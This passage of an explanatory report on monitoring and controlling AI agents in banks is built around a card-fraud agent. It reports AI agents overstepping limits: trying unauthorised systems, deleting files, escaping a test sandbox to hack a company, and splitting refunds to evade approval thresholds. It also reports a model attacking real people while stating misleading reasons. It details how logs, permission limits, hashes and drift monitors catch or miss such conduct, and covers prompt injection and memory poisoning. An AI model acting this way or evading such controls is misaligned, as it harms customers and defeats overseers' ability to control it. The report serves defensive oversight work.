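| Result | The customer replies that she did not make the payment | The full reply, with any errors and repeated attempts |
| Hand-off | A second agent receives the case and orders a new card | What the first agent passed on and whether the second accepted it |
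| Final effect | The card stops working | Confirmation from the card system and, later, whether the payment was fraudulent |

The software around the agent should write this log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Deloitte warns that agents may be able to conceal their behaviour and recommends tool-use logs that nobody can alter.

Even an unaltered log can be wrong about an action's effect, because "card blocked" may only mean that the agent sent the request. The bank can check by comparing the log with the card system's own records every night. If a block appears in the log but not in the card system, the action failed. A block made under the agent's login but missing from the log is more serious, because it means that the agent, or someone using its login, acted without being logged.

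This matching only works if the bank can tell its agents apart. The June draft from the Financial Stability Board suggests giving each agent its own documented identifier, since three agents sharing one login would look identical in the card system. The draft also suggests recording key intermediate steps, including the agent's reasoning at each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it used, and what it counted as success. That last item can expose misunderstandings, such as an agent counting a customer as "contacted" when the text message never arrived.

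### A right answer can hide a wrong step

Suppose 70% of the alerts that reach the agent concern real fraud. An agent that blocked every card without investigating would be right 70% of the time, and in those cases the result would look as good as that of a careful investigation. A reviewer could tell only from the log that the agent had never compared the devices or asked the customer.

An improper step can help the agent reach the right answer. If the list of known devices is unavailable, the agent might find the same information in a restricted database that its login happens to open. The agent may also follow every rule and still block a card wrongly because the customer has forgotten making the payment.

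The bank therefore needs to score an agent's results and its conduct separately. The Financial Stability Board wants institutions to consider whether an agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its goal, and says that how to assess this is still being researched. Experiments that grade only finished work, such as the spreadsheet test by Krumdick and colleagues, can't show whether the agent acted appropriately. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) mentions a live benchmark for agents that trade shares and cryptocurrencies, but an agent can make a profit while breaking a risk limit.

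An agent's actions are in one respect easier to check than a written summary, because tool calls have a fixed form. Each call names a tool, an account and perhaps an amount, so ordinary software can check every call instead of a sample. The software can confirm that the agent compared the devices before blocking the card and sent the message to the phone number on file. An expert or a second model still has to judge whether the agent interpreted the customer's reply sensibly.

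Software can also learn which sequences of steps are normal. If 95% of test cases followed one of six sequences, the bank might review any live case that follows a different one. Some unusual sequences will be sensible responses to unusual cases, so they don't by themselves show that the system made a mistake.

### Signals, limits and responses

The limits in this table are examples for a small pilot. A bank would have to set its own, using test results and an early period of close observation.

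| What to monitor | Signal | Example limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of reviewed cases with the right result and all required steps | Below 95% in a week | Send new cases to investigators and find the failing step |
| Scope and permissions | Tool calls outside the approved list | One that succeeds, or five blocked attempts in a day | Suspend the login and investigate |
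| Data access | Other customers' records opened per case | More than two | Hold the case until someone checks the reason |
| Memory | Decisions that relied on a saved note with no verified source | Any | Remove the note and recheck those decisions |
| Cumulative effects | Total refunds in the past 24 hours | £300 per customer or £1,000 for the pilot | Stop further refunds pending review |
| Interaction with other agents | Messages between agents per case, and unaccepted hand-offs | Ten messages, or five minutes without acceptance | Break the exchange and pass the case to a person |
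| Manipulation | Planted test instructions that the agent obeys | Any | Stop the agent acting on that type of text |

### Twenty steps at 99%

If a case takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If an agent handles each case in 20 steps, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, nearly one case in five would contain an error. For 99% of cases to be error-free, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. With 200 steps at 99%, only 13% of cases would be error-free.

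In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, because errors cluster in difficult cases. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth each step succeeds only 90% of the time. The average step is still 99% reliable, but the share of cases without errors is now

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.91.

In this situation the bank should try to identify the difficult tenth of cases and give them to investigators, which would achieve more than making every step slightly better. Depending on how the errors cluster, the share of cases completed without an error could be anywhere from 80%, if no case had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same 1% of cases.

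One error can also cause others. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at step two may carry out the next 18 steps correctly, but on the wrong account. But the agent or the software around it may also detect a mistake and repair it. If they repaired 80% of errors, the effective reliability of each step would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and about 96% of 20-step cases would finish without an unrepaired error.

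For these reasons, the bank should measure how often whole cases succeed instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps. The step rates are still useful for finding where cases go wrong.

Failures may also be linked across cases. If each case failed independently 18% of the time, a batch of 1,000 would usually contain between 158 and 206 failures. A count of 400 would point to a common cause, such as a model update that made the agent misread dates.

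### Permissions and data

In its draft, the Financial Stability Board says agents should have only the permissions their tasks require. It also asks institutions to watch patterns of tool access for signs that an agent's scope is growing or that someone is misusing the agent. Its examples are an agent that queries databases it doesn't need and one that opens more customer records than its task requires.

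The bank can start by comparing the permissions it granted with those the agent uses. If the card agent has 30 permissions and has used eight in three months, the bank can probably remove most of the other 22, though it may want to keep a few for emergencies.

Blocked attempts are also worth monitoring. An agent that tries to open the refund system 50 times a day and fails every time has done no harm yet, but it may have misunderstood its task, or a fraudster may be manipulating it.

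Data access is harder to limit because an agent sometimes has good reason to open other customers' records, for instance if several accounts share a suspicious device. A rigid cap would stop the agent from finding a fraud ring. It would also miss a gradual rise in the number of records opened. If the average rose from four records per case to seven, a 75% increase, the agent might still never exceed a cap of ten. The bank should therefore compare the monthly average with the baseline as well as checking unusual cases.

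Monitoring after the event is of little use when nobody can reverse the action. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but give their own views, argue mathematically that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so the conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, but the practical advice is still sensible. A bank can let an agent block cards and check the blocks afterwards, because staff can quickly unblock a card. For a transfer to an outside account, the software should enforce limits before the money leaves.

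### What the agent remembers

Some agents save notes from one case and use them in later ones. Suppose a fraudster steals the customer's phone and tells the agent that the customer often shops at night. The agent saves this as a fact about her, and a month later it relies on that note to close the alert on the £900 payment. The Financial Stability Board uses the term "memory poisoning" for planting malicious data in an agent's knowledge base.

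Memory can also cause harm without an attack. Deloitte gives the example of a customer service agent that recalls personal information from one customer's case and shares it with another customer.

The log should record every note the agent saves, where the information came from and which later decisions relied on it. If a note turns out to be false, staff can then find the decisions it affected.

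To measure how much an agent's memory affects its decisions, the bank can rerun 200 old cases in a test environment with the memory removed. Some decisions would change on any rerun, so the bank also needs to rerun the cases with the memory intact. If 16 decisions change without the memory and four change with it, removing the memory probably accounts for about 12 of the 16 changes. Staff can then read the notes in memory that are relevant to the changed decisions and judge whether those notes should have had any influence.

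### Forty refunds of £90

Suppose the bank now lets the agent issue refunds of up to £100, and the agent issues 40 refunds of £90. Every refund is within the limit, but together they come to £3,600.

This could happen in several ways. A fraudster might submit 40 small claims, or a slow connection might make the agent repeat a refund that has already gone through. The agent might also split one claim for £3,600 into 40 parts because the whole amount exceeds its limit. Deloitte calls a similar risk with groups of agents "approval-threshold arbitrage". The agents could learn to avoid an approval limit without being told to, while each step still appeared to comply with policy.

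A clerk would normally understand that splitting a claim defeats the purpose of the limit, but a bank can't assume that an agent will. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees", but the final text drops this idea and warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Deloitte also compares agents to employees. This comparison is reasonable for identifying agents and recording their actions, but it is a poor guide to what they will understand.

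The bank therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single refunds, and it must decide which totals to count. A limit per customer would miss a fraudster with 40 customer accounts. A limit per receiving account would catch the fraud if all the money went to one account, and a limit across all agents would restrict the loss even if the money went to several.

The period a limit covers also matters. Under a limit of £1,000 per calendar day, an agent could issue 11 refunds of £90 just before midnight and another 11 just after, paying out £1,980 within minutes. A limit that always covers the previous 24 hours prevents this.

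Several agents working at once can also exceed a limit together, even if each one checks it first. Suppose the total is £900 and ten agents each check whether they can add £90. Each calculates a new total of £990, which is within the limit, and goes ahead, so the total reaches £1,800. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each amount before it lets the next agent check.

A formula from Nagaraj and Lee, adapted from the standard calculation of expected credit losses, helps show the value of such limits. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. Suppose one case in 1,000 triggers a fault that makes the agent issue wrongful refunds of £90. If it issues 40 before anyone stops it, the expected loss is 0.001 × £90 × 40, or £3.60 per case. A limit of £300 per customer would stop it after three refunds and reduce the expected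 loss by more than 90%, to £0.27, without making the agent any more reliable.

The bank should also limit totals that don't involve money, such as the number of cards blocked per hour. These limits need more care than limits on money, because the agent may need to block thousands of cards during a real wave of fraud. If the agent exceeds a limit, the bank should quickly bring in a person, who can raise it if the fraud is real.

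### When agents work together

In the card case, the first agent might proceed as if the second had ordered a new card, while the second waits for the first to confirm the address. The customer is then left without a card, even though neither agent has made an obvious mistake.

Deloitte lists such coordination failures among the risks of using several agents. Agents can also keep triggering one another, as when a reconciliation agent and a settlement agent restart each other's work until they delay trades. Errors may also spread between agents. If an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, it can mislead the agents that look for money laundering.

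Monitoring each agent separately could miss all of these problems, because every message might look normal on its own. To follow a case across agents, the bank needs to give it a single number that all the agents use, and record which agent requested each action. Software can then count the messages in a case and flag any hand-off that no agent has accepted.

Agents can also get around permissions by making requests to other agents. The card agent, for example, may be unable to issue refunds itself but able to ask a refund agent for one. The bank should therefore check whether the card agent was authorized to make the request, as well as whether the refund agent may issue refunds.

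Agents built on the same model probably share some of its faults, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents cannot diversify this risk away. A bank should record which model each agent uses, so that it can recognise several simultaneous failures as one problem.

The same risk extends beyond a single bank. Gong argues that the effect of AI on financial stability depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern their agents. His evidence is exploratory and does not validate his full model. Still, a bank cannot tell from its own logs whether agents at other banks are all selling the same shares.

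### Text written to mislead the agent

Prompt injection can reach the agent through customers' replies, attached documents and perhaps the name of a shop on a payment. Filters can search for suspicious phrases, but a fraudster can reword them.

A change of plan after the agent reads outside text may be a better signal. If the agent planned to compare the devices but closed the alert right after reading a reply, the bank should find out why. Many such changes will be legitimate, because the agent is supposed to respond to what customers tell it.

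The bank can also plant test messages containing harmless fake instructions and count how many the agent obeys. If it obeys none out of 100, that is encouraging, but it doesn't give the bank a reliable upper bound on the risk, because attackers don't choose messages at random. They keep trying until one works, then reuse it. It is therefore safer to require independent evidence for important actions. For example, the bank can prevent the agent from closing an alert based on a message alone.

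### Agent Reliability Profiles

Banks, vendors and regulators have no common way to describe what an agent may do and what keeps it within its limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard document for this. Hsu, a former head of the OCC, and two of his co-authors work at MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

A Profile makes the claim that an agent works reliably within a boundary, which has four parts:

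- The autonomy tier runs from T0, for systems that can only read or make suggestions, to T4, for those that act without approval while software blocks anything outside their limits.
- The operational design domain is the setting in which the agent may work. For the card agent, it might be personal debit cards in the UK.
- The classes of action are those the agent may and may not take. The card agent might be allowed to message customers and block cards, but not to change a customer's phone number.
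- The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as a limit on blocks per hour.

The tiers measure a system's freedom to act, regardless of its technology. The example for T4 is a card-fraud model that approves or declines payments within milliseconds under preset rules. The model does no planning, so most banks would probably call it traditional AI.

Each part of the claim can be tested and found false. If the card agent's login lets it change phone numbers, the claim about its actions is false even if it has never changed one. If a documented safeguard is missing from the running system, the claim about its controls is false. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no Profile, however well it performs on average. The Profile expires after a set period, and a new model, tool or login can invalidate it sooner or narrow what it covers.

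The strength of the evidence depends on the Profile's level. At Level 1 the bank only compiles evidence it already has, so the Profile is little more than an organised statement of what the bank believes. At Level 2 the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests.

Separate Profiles would be less useful for banks where employees build agents in large numbers. At BNY, a US bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own Profile, which would claim that no agent built there can exceed a set limit on what it can do. One breach would disprove that claim and void the Profiles of all the agents that depend on it. This rule is strict, but a fault in the platform, such as a login template that grants too much access, could affect every agent at once.

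Hsu and colleagues circulated the proposal as a working draft for comment in September 2026. Their abstract describes an evaluation method and a staged programme for introducing Profiles, but reports no test results. A useful trial would check whether two teams produce the same Profile for the same agent, and whether agents with stronger Profiles cause fewer incidents.

### The limits of action logs

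An agent that handles 10,000 alerts a day, taking 20 steps on each, produces 200,000 log entries. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 70 people working eight-hour days. Software has to do most of the checking, but it also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one entry in 1,000, staff will receive 200 false alarms a day. If only two real problems are mixed in with them, staff may soon stop looking carefully.

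Grouping alarms by case and prioritizing actions that are hard to reverse would help. Deloitte suggests "guardian agents", which monitor other agents in real time and flag anomalies. These might reduce the workload, but they can also make mistakes, and the bank would have to monitor them too.

Logs also create a privacy risk. A full log of the card case contains the customer's payments, phone number and messages, so it is a second copy of her data that engineers, auditors and vendors may want to read. The bank could log only which records and fields the agent opened, not their contents. But if someone later corrected a record, the bank would no longer know what the agent had seen. One compromise is to keep the full log briefly, with tightly restricted access, and the shorter log for longer.

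When a vendor runs the agent, the bank can log every request that reaches its own databases and card system, but it may not see whether the agent also passed data to another service. Contracts can give the bank rights to information and audits. If the vendor will not provide enough information, the Financial Stability Board suggests compensating controls, such as limiting the system to less important and less risky uses at first.

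The agent's stated reasoning is the hardest part of the log to interpret. The model generates this explanation like any other text, and it may not describe what caused the action. For example, an agent may record that it blocked a card because the device was unfamiliar, when it actually did so because of a note in its memory.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a mismatch of this kind in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, which they repeatedly edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model either agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

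These tests show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of sensible behaviour. They recreated one severe incident, so they don't measure how often a bank's agent would give misleading reasons. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A bank can use an agent's stated reasons as clues when investigating, but it should base its alarms on what the agent did.

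## How should monitoring differ at each stage of the lifecycle?

A bank can monitor an agent's actions only if it built the action log, gave the agent its own login and set the largest refund the agent could issue long before launch. With a traditional model, the bank can add many of the checks later because it usually stores the scores and outcomes anyway.

The table gives the main check at each stage. The last column shows whether the check on agents is based on evidence or on expert judgement.

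| Stage | Traditional AI | Generative AI | Agentic AI | Basis for the agentic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Harm that a wrong score could cause | Who will rely on the text, and for what | What the agent can reach and do without approval | Judgement |
| Design and development | Whether the training data resemble current cases | Which documents, prompts and filters the system will use | Whether the log would let staff reconstruct a case | Judgement |
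| Verification and validation | Accuracy on unseen cases | Serious errors found by expert reviewers | Whole sequences of actions in a simulated bank | One insurer's tests, plus judgement |
| Deployment | Live scores match the validated model's | Live model, prompt and filters match the tested ones | Permissions match the evidence gathered so far | Judgement |
| Operation and monitoring | Drift, and scores against outcomes | Errors in a sample of current outputs | Actions, permissions used and cumulative effects | Judgement |
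| Re-evaluation | Whether the model still suits current conditions | Fixed test set after a new model or prompt | Retest after a change to the model, instructions, tools or connected systems | Experiments show that changes matter, but not that this policy works best |
| Retirement | Archive the model and data behind past decisions | Archive prompts and outputs, and end the vendor's access to data | Revoke logins, cancel scheduled tasks and deal with memory | Judgement |

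The card agent uses a fraud score and writes to customers, so all three columns apply to it.

### Rating access and freedom at inception

An agent's first rating should cover its access and autonomy as well as the importance of its task. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for this:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is the worst harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. Agents scoring at least 28.5 go in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 go in the bottom one.

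Suppose an agent only files closed fraud cases but has a login to the full customer database. It works without review (A = 5) and has one tool for reading records and another for writing case notes (T = 3). If the bank rates the worst harm at 2 because a misfiled case is easy to fix, the agent scores 7.2 and falls in the bottom tier. If the bank considers a leaked database and rates the harm at 8, the agent scores 25.2, close to the top tier. The tool score doesn't reflect how much data the agent can reach, since a tool that reads one customer's records adds the same 0.5 as a tool that reads everyone's.

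Another problem is that forty tools that read internal data and four that wire money both reach the maximum of 20. An agent that prepares wire transfers for a person to approve might have I = 9, A = 1 and T = 20. Its score of 13.4 would put it in the bottom tier, where Narayanan and Nagaraj require only basic checks on outputs. They chose the maximum for a simulation and expect banks to adjust it. A bank could also add an override, such as keeping an agent out of the bottom tier if it can make irreversible changes or read every customer's records.

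### Deciding what to log during design

If the agent's software doesn't record an event, nobody can recover it later, so designers should check whether someone unfamiliar with a case could reconstruct it from the log. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the difference between the evidence a reviewer needs and the evidence the institution can still provide.

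Information theory gives a minimum for what the log must contain. Suppose the agent blocked a card, and eight equally likely sequences of steps could have led to the block. To identify the right one, the log needs at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the steps. An entry that only records "card blocked" contains none. Even a large log can have too little of this information. For example, a million entries about server speed don't help distinguish the eight sequences.

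Hand-offs between agents need particular care. If the first agent summarises a customer's reply as "she denies the payment" when she wrote that she wasn't sure, the second agent can't recover her doubt from the summary. The log should therefore keep her reply as well as the summary.

### Testing sequences of actions in a simulated bank

Validators need a copy of the systems the agent will act on, filled with invented customers, so that nobody is harmed if the agent wrongly blocks a card. They give the agent a case, let it finish, and then check the steps it took and the final state of the simulated card system.

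They cannot test every sequence. An agent with eight tools has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five calls, even before the testers vary the customer. It is more practical to begin with results that must never occur, such as a double refund, and create conditions that might produce them:

- The messaging system sends a text but reports a failure, so the agent may send it again.
- A customer confirms a payment and then takes the confirmation back.
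- The name of a shop contains an instruction to close the alert.
- Two alerts about the same card arrive together.

Tests of this kind can find serious faults. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A single case study can't show how common such faults are.

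Banks must also isolate the simulation. CNA reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank's simulated card system should hold no working passwords and have no connection to the real one.

### Widening permissions in steps

Simulated customers are never quite like real ones, so a bank can start by limiting the agent to recommendations and give it more freedom as evidence accumulates. The numbers below are illustrative.

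| Step | What the card agent may do | Criteria for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend | Read the case and suggest an action | 1,000 cases, at least 95% of suggestions correct, no attempt to use an unapproved tool |
| 2. Act with approval | Message customers and block cards once an investigator agrees | 1,000 actions with no serious error found when experts recheck them |
| 3. Act alone within tight limits | Block cards for suspicious payments under £1,000 | Three months with no breach of limits and fewer than 2% of blocks reversed |
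| 4. Act alone within wider limits | Block any personal debit card | None, but the agent returns to step 3 after a breach |

The bank should set these criteria in advance, as it does with a model's accuracy limits. It also needs separate criteria for each power, because even a thousand correct card blocks are little evidence of how the agent would handle refunds.

Even an agent that meets the second criterion, with no serious errors in 1,000 actions, could have an error rate of up to about 0.3% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, an agent that blocks 500 cards a day would make one or two serious mistakes daily. That may be acceptable for card blocks, but not for irreversible transfers. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested human approval for transactions above set thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Some actions might therefore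 stay at step 2 permanently.

Consistency alone would be a bad criterion. In one of Han's experiments, a small language model approved all 32 real credit applications it received, including 12 that an earlier credit model had denied. The language model scored perfectly on reproducibility because it gave identical answers every time. The pilot should include cases with different correct answers and check that the agent can tell them apart.

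### Changes that leave no record

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent can change in important ways while its inventory entry stays the same.

The fraud agent's purpose can change without any change to the model. For example, a manager might add a line to its instructions telling it to offer worried customers an insurance product. Its tools can change too. If the card-system team adds a refund function to a connection the agent already uses, the agent may start issuing refunds if it chooses its own tools. Its validation can also go out of date overnight if the provider updates the language model. The inventory will still list the agent as validated, even though the model that was tested is no longer running.

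Narayanan and Nagaraj would therefore connect the inventory to the live systems. Each entry would contain a hash of the agent's instructions, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. Software would compare this hash with the hash of the instructions in use and suspend the agent if the two differed. It would check top-tier agents on every run. An agent without a current validation could not run.

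They would also suspend every affected agent when the provider releases a new model version, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. This seems too strict, because if all of a bank's agents used the same model, one update could stop them all, perhaps during a wave of fraud. Pinning the old version during the tests would be safer where the provider allows it. The software would also check for new versions at most once an hour, and it could miss a change the provider made without changing the version number.

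The inventory would map which agents depend on which others. If an agent failed its tests, every agent that relied on it, directly or indirectly, would stop. In a simulation with 17 invented agents, the researchers made a trade-execution agent fail, and the rule stopped its six dependents and left the other ten running. That result follows from the rule, so it confirms that the code works but doesn't show that the rule would make a bank safer.

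The same paper proposes a way to detect drift in an agent's reasoning. Software converts the agent's written reasoning into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then compares the average vector from approved runs with the average from the latest 100 runs, using

D = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two averages. In the simulation, the method flagged all seven agents whose vectors the researchers had shifted and none of the other ten. But the vectors were artificial, the shift was large, and no language model took part. Narayanan and Nagaraj also accept that written reasoning may not reflect what caused an action.

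The simulation's most useful result is that an alarm threshold can be too low if it is set with different sample sizes from the live check. A bank with 500 approved runs might split them into two halves and use the normal distance between the halves to set the threshold. In the simulation, this caused alarms for about 90% of top-tier agents that had not changed, instead of the intended 5%. The live check compares all 500 approved runs with only 100 new ones, so it has more random variation. That variation grows with 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, compared with 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 solves the problem, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

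### What an agent's inventory entry needs

A traditional entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, outputs, business line, materiality, validation status and monitoring status. An agent's entry also needs:

- the provider and exact version of its language model
- the current version of its instructions
- each tool, and whether its effects are reversible
- each login, and what that login permits
- its degree of autonomy and current permission step
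- the agents and services it depends on, and those that depend on it
- what it keeps in memory, where and for how long
- any tasks it has scheduled
- the changes that trigger a retest

Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme covers the model version, instructions, tools, autonomy, dependencies and some triggers. Adding logins, memory and scheduled tasks is a matter of judgement, but a bank that doesn't record them will struggle to shut the agent down later.

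Software should fill in as much of an agent's inventory entry as possible, because banks already struggle to keep their inventories complete by hand. It could compare the listed permissions with the agent's actual permissions every night. If the agent had a permission that the inventory didn't list, someone would need to find out who granted it.

### Do these changes alter decisions?

Han ran four relevant studies. The first used 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, spanning 185 days, judged each case three times under the same instructions. The second release's most common verdict matched the first's in every case. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 cases, and the three that changed were not the same for both.

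All three new verdicts were more cautious, such as holding an investment instead of buying it, and some may have been better. The estimate is also imprecise, since it rests on three changes in 32 cases. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of changed verdicts would run from about 3% to 24%.

The second study kept the model fixed and changed the workflow. A single agent and a group of ten, all using the same small Llama model, judged the 32 cases with the randomness setting at zero. Each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time it was run, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. Reorganising its agents can therefore change a bank's decisions as much as changing the model. The effect may differ in size with the larger models that banks are likely to use, and it also depends on the roles Han gave the agents.

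The third study used a traditional credit model, which Han retrained on more data without changing the code or decision thresholds. Overall accuracy on 1,937 test applications was practically the same (AUC 0.790 for both versions), but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's predicted risk fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the 0.55 cutoff for denial, so the application was referred to a person instead of denied. Someone who had only the new version could not reproduce the original denial.

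This problem also affects other AI systems. A bank can easily archive a small credit model, but an outside provider usually controls the language model behind an agent. Providers can also remove settings that a bank needs to repeat a decision. When Han tried to run Claude Opus 5 with randomness set to zero, the provider's system rejected the request because it no longer supported that setting.

In the fourth study, groups of up to 50 agents judged 32 real credit applications. With 50 agents, one Llama model usually denied 30 of the 32 applications, while a larger one usually referred 30 of them to a person. Both groups were fairly consistent, but mostly because each gave nearly every application the same decision.

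Han concludes that a bank should decide again how much authority an agent should have whenever its model, workflow or connected services change materially. The studies support the premise that such changes can alter decisions. They did not test whether reviews triggered by changes catch more problems than scheduled reviews, or at what cost.

The triggers still make sense, because a bank that relies on annual reviews will find a randomly timed change six months later on average. But the bank needs scheduled reviews too, because a new kind of scam can make an agent's decisions worse without any change to its software.

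### An agent that changes every week

Suppose the card agent changes 52 times a year, and a full revalidation takes 15 staff-days. Revalidating after every change would take 780 staff-days a year, which is full-time work for between three and four people. If each revalidation took two calendar weeks, the next change would arrive before the testers had finished the last one.

Sorting changes into tiers makes this manageable. The workloads here are assumptions.

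| Tier of change | Examples | Response | Changes a year | Staff-days each | Total staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Corrected spelling in a message, new screen layout | Automatic rerun of test cases, with a quick review | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Moderate | New instruction, new read-only data source | Simulated cases that involve the changed part | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Major | New language model, new power to move money, reorganised workflow | Full revalidation and a fresh decision on permissions | 3 | 15 | 45 |
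| Total | | | 52 | | 82 |

The total is about a tenth of 780 staff-days. If half the minor changes turned out to be moderate, it would rise to 137, still less than a fifth.

Reducing retesting for minor changes depends on classifying changes honestly. Developers who want to release a feature quickly have a reason to call it minor, so the rules should depend on what changed instead of how large the change seems. Any new permission should count as major, even if it took one line of code. Narayanan and Nagaraj would go further and fully retest an agent after any edit to its main instructions, because a few words can change its behaviour. A bank could compromise by treating these edits as moderate unless tests show that the agent's decisions have changed.

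The automatic rerun needs enough cases to detect a change that affects few decisions. If a supposedly minor change alters 1% of decisions, a set of 300 random cases has a 95% chance of including at least one altered decision (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With 32 cases, the number in Han's experiments, the chance is only 28%.

Small changes can also add up. If the bank allows each minor change to alter 0.5% of decisions, 40 of them could alter as many as 20%. The rerun should therefore compare the agent with the last fully validated version as well as with last week's. Once the total difference passes a set limit, the bank should fully revalidate the agent, even if every change was minor.

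A bank could bundle its own changes into monthly releases to reduce the number of tests. But security fixes can't wait for the next release, and when a release fails its tests, staff have to work out which change caused the failure.

### Retiring an agent

When a bank replaces a traditional fraud model, it stops running payments through the old one and archives it. Retiring an agent takes more than switching off its language model, because the agent's logins may still work and other systems may still be carrying out its requests. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme has four phases (discovery, registration, validation and monitoring) but none for retirement, so the steps here rest on judgement.

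When a bank retires an agent, staff should first stop new cases from reaching it and hand its open cases to someone else. They can then revoke every login listed in the inventory, including any that vendors issued. The agent may also have scheduled messages or refunds that could still run under another system's login, so staff have to find each one and cancel it or give it a new owner.

The bank should then try the old logins to confirm that they fail, and keep an alert on them for a few months. An attempt to use one may mean that part of the agent is still running or that an attacker has stolen the password.

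Memory is harder to deal with because the bank may need the agent's notes to answer a complaint about an old decision, but keeping them all indefinitely would needlessly expose customers' personal information. The bank can archive the notes that affected decisions, restrict access to them and delete them when the legal retention period ends. Copying the whole memory into a replacement agent would also copy every false note. Staff should also check any memory shared with other agents, which may still be relying on a note that a fraudster planted a year earlier.

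## Can people step in, and can an agent be stopped, in time?

Retiring an agent can take weeks, but staff may need to stop a faulty one within minutes. Stopping it in time depends on how soon they notice the fault and whether the person who notices has the power to act.

### Six forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists six common forms of human oversight. A bank can combine them, and the card agent might have all six.

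| Form | What people do | Example with the card agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | An investigator approves each refund before the money leaves |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | The agent blocks cards alone but passes the case on if the customer's reply is unclear |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much freedom the agent has | The head of fraud operations lets it block cards but not change phone numbers |
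| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that watches the agent | A second system alerts the fraud team when blocks in one city double |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the agent | The duty manager stops all new blocks |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct mistakes | A customer challenges a block and an investigator reviews it |

The Board considers it appropriate for a person to approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. It makes sense for an agent to need approval for a refund, which can usually wait an hour, but not for a card block. A block often can't wait because the fraudster may still be spending, and staff can quickly reverse a wrong one.

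Appeals only help with mistakes that customers notice. A customer will soon find out that her card doesn't work, but she won't know that the agent read her records while investigating somebody else.

According to CNA, the Board's final text says that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Where possible, ordinary software rather than the agent should apply these triggers, because an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

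### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take

10,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours,

or 42 eight-hour shifts. Even that assumes nobody takes a break. If reviewers spend 80% of each shift reviewing, the bank needs 52 of them every day, and much of the saving from using an agent disappears.

Requiring approval also creates a queue. Forty-two reviewers working without a break can just about clear 10,000 actions in a day. If a wave of fraud doubled the number of actions, nearly 10,000 would still be waiting that evening, and many of those would be blocks on cards that fraudsters were using.

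Reviewing 1% of the actions takes only 3.3 hours, but the benefit depends on which actions are chosen. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions are seriously wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. If software ranks the actions by risk and places 25 of the wrong ones in its top 100, a careful reviewer will find those 25.

The ranking may miss kinds of error that nobody expected, so the bank could use 80 of its daily reviews for the riskiest actions and 20 for actions chosen at random. Over 30 days, it would review 600 random actions and find about three errors if the error rate stayed at 0.5%. If it found ten, the agent would probably have become less reliable, and the bank should check whether its ranking was missing the new errors.

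The bank can also require approval only for risky actions. If 200 of the 10,000 actions move money, one person can check all 200 in under seven hours. The Financial Stability Board also suggests dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. This would need two people, but only for a few cases.

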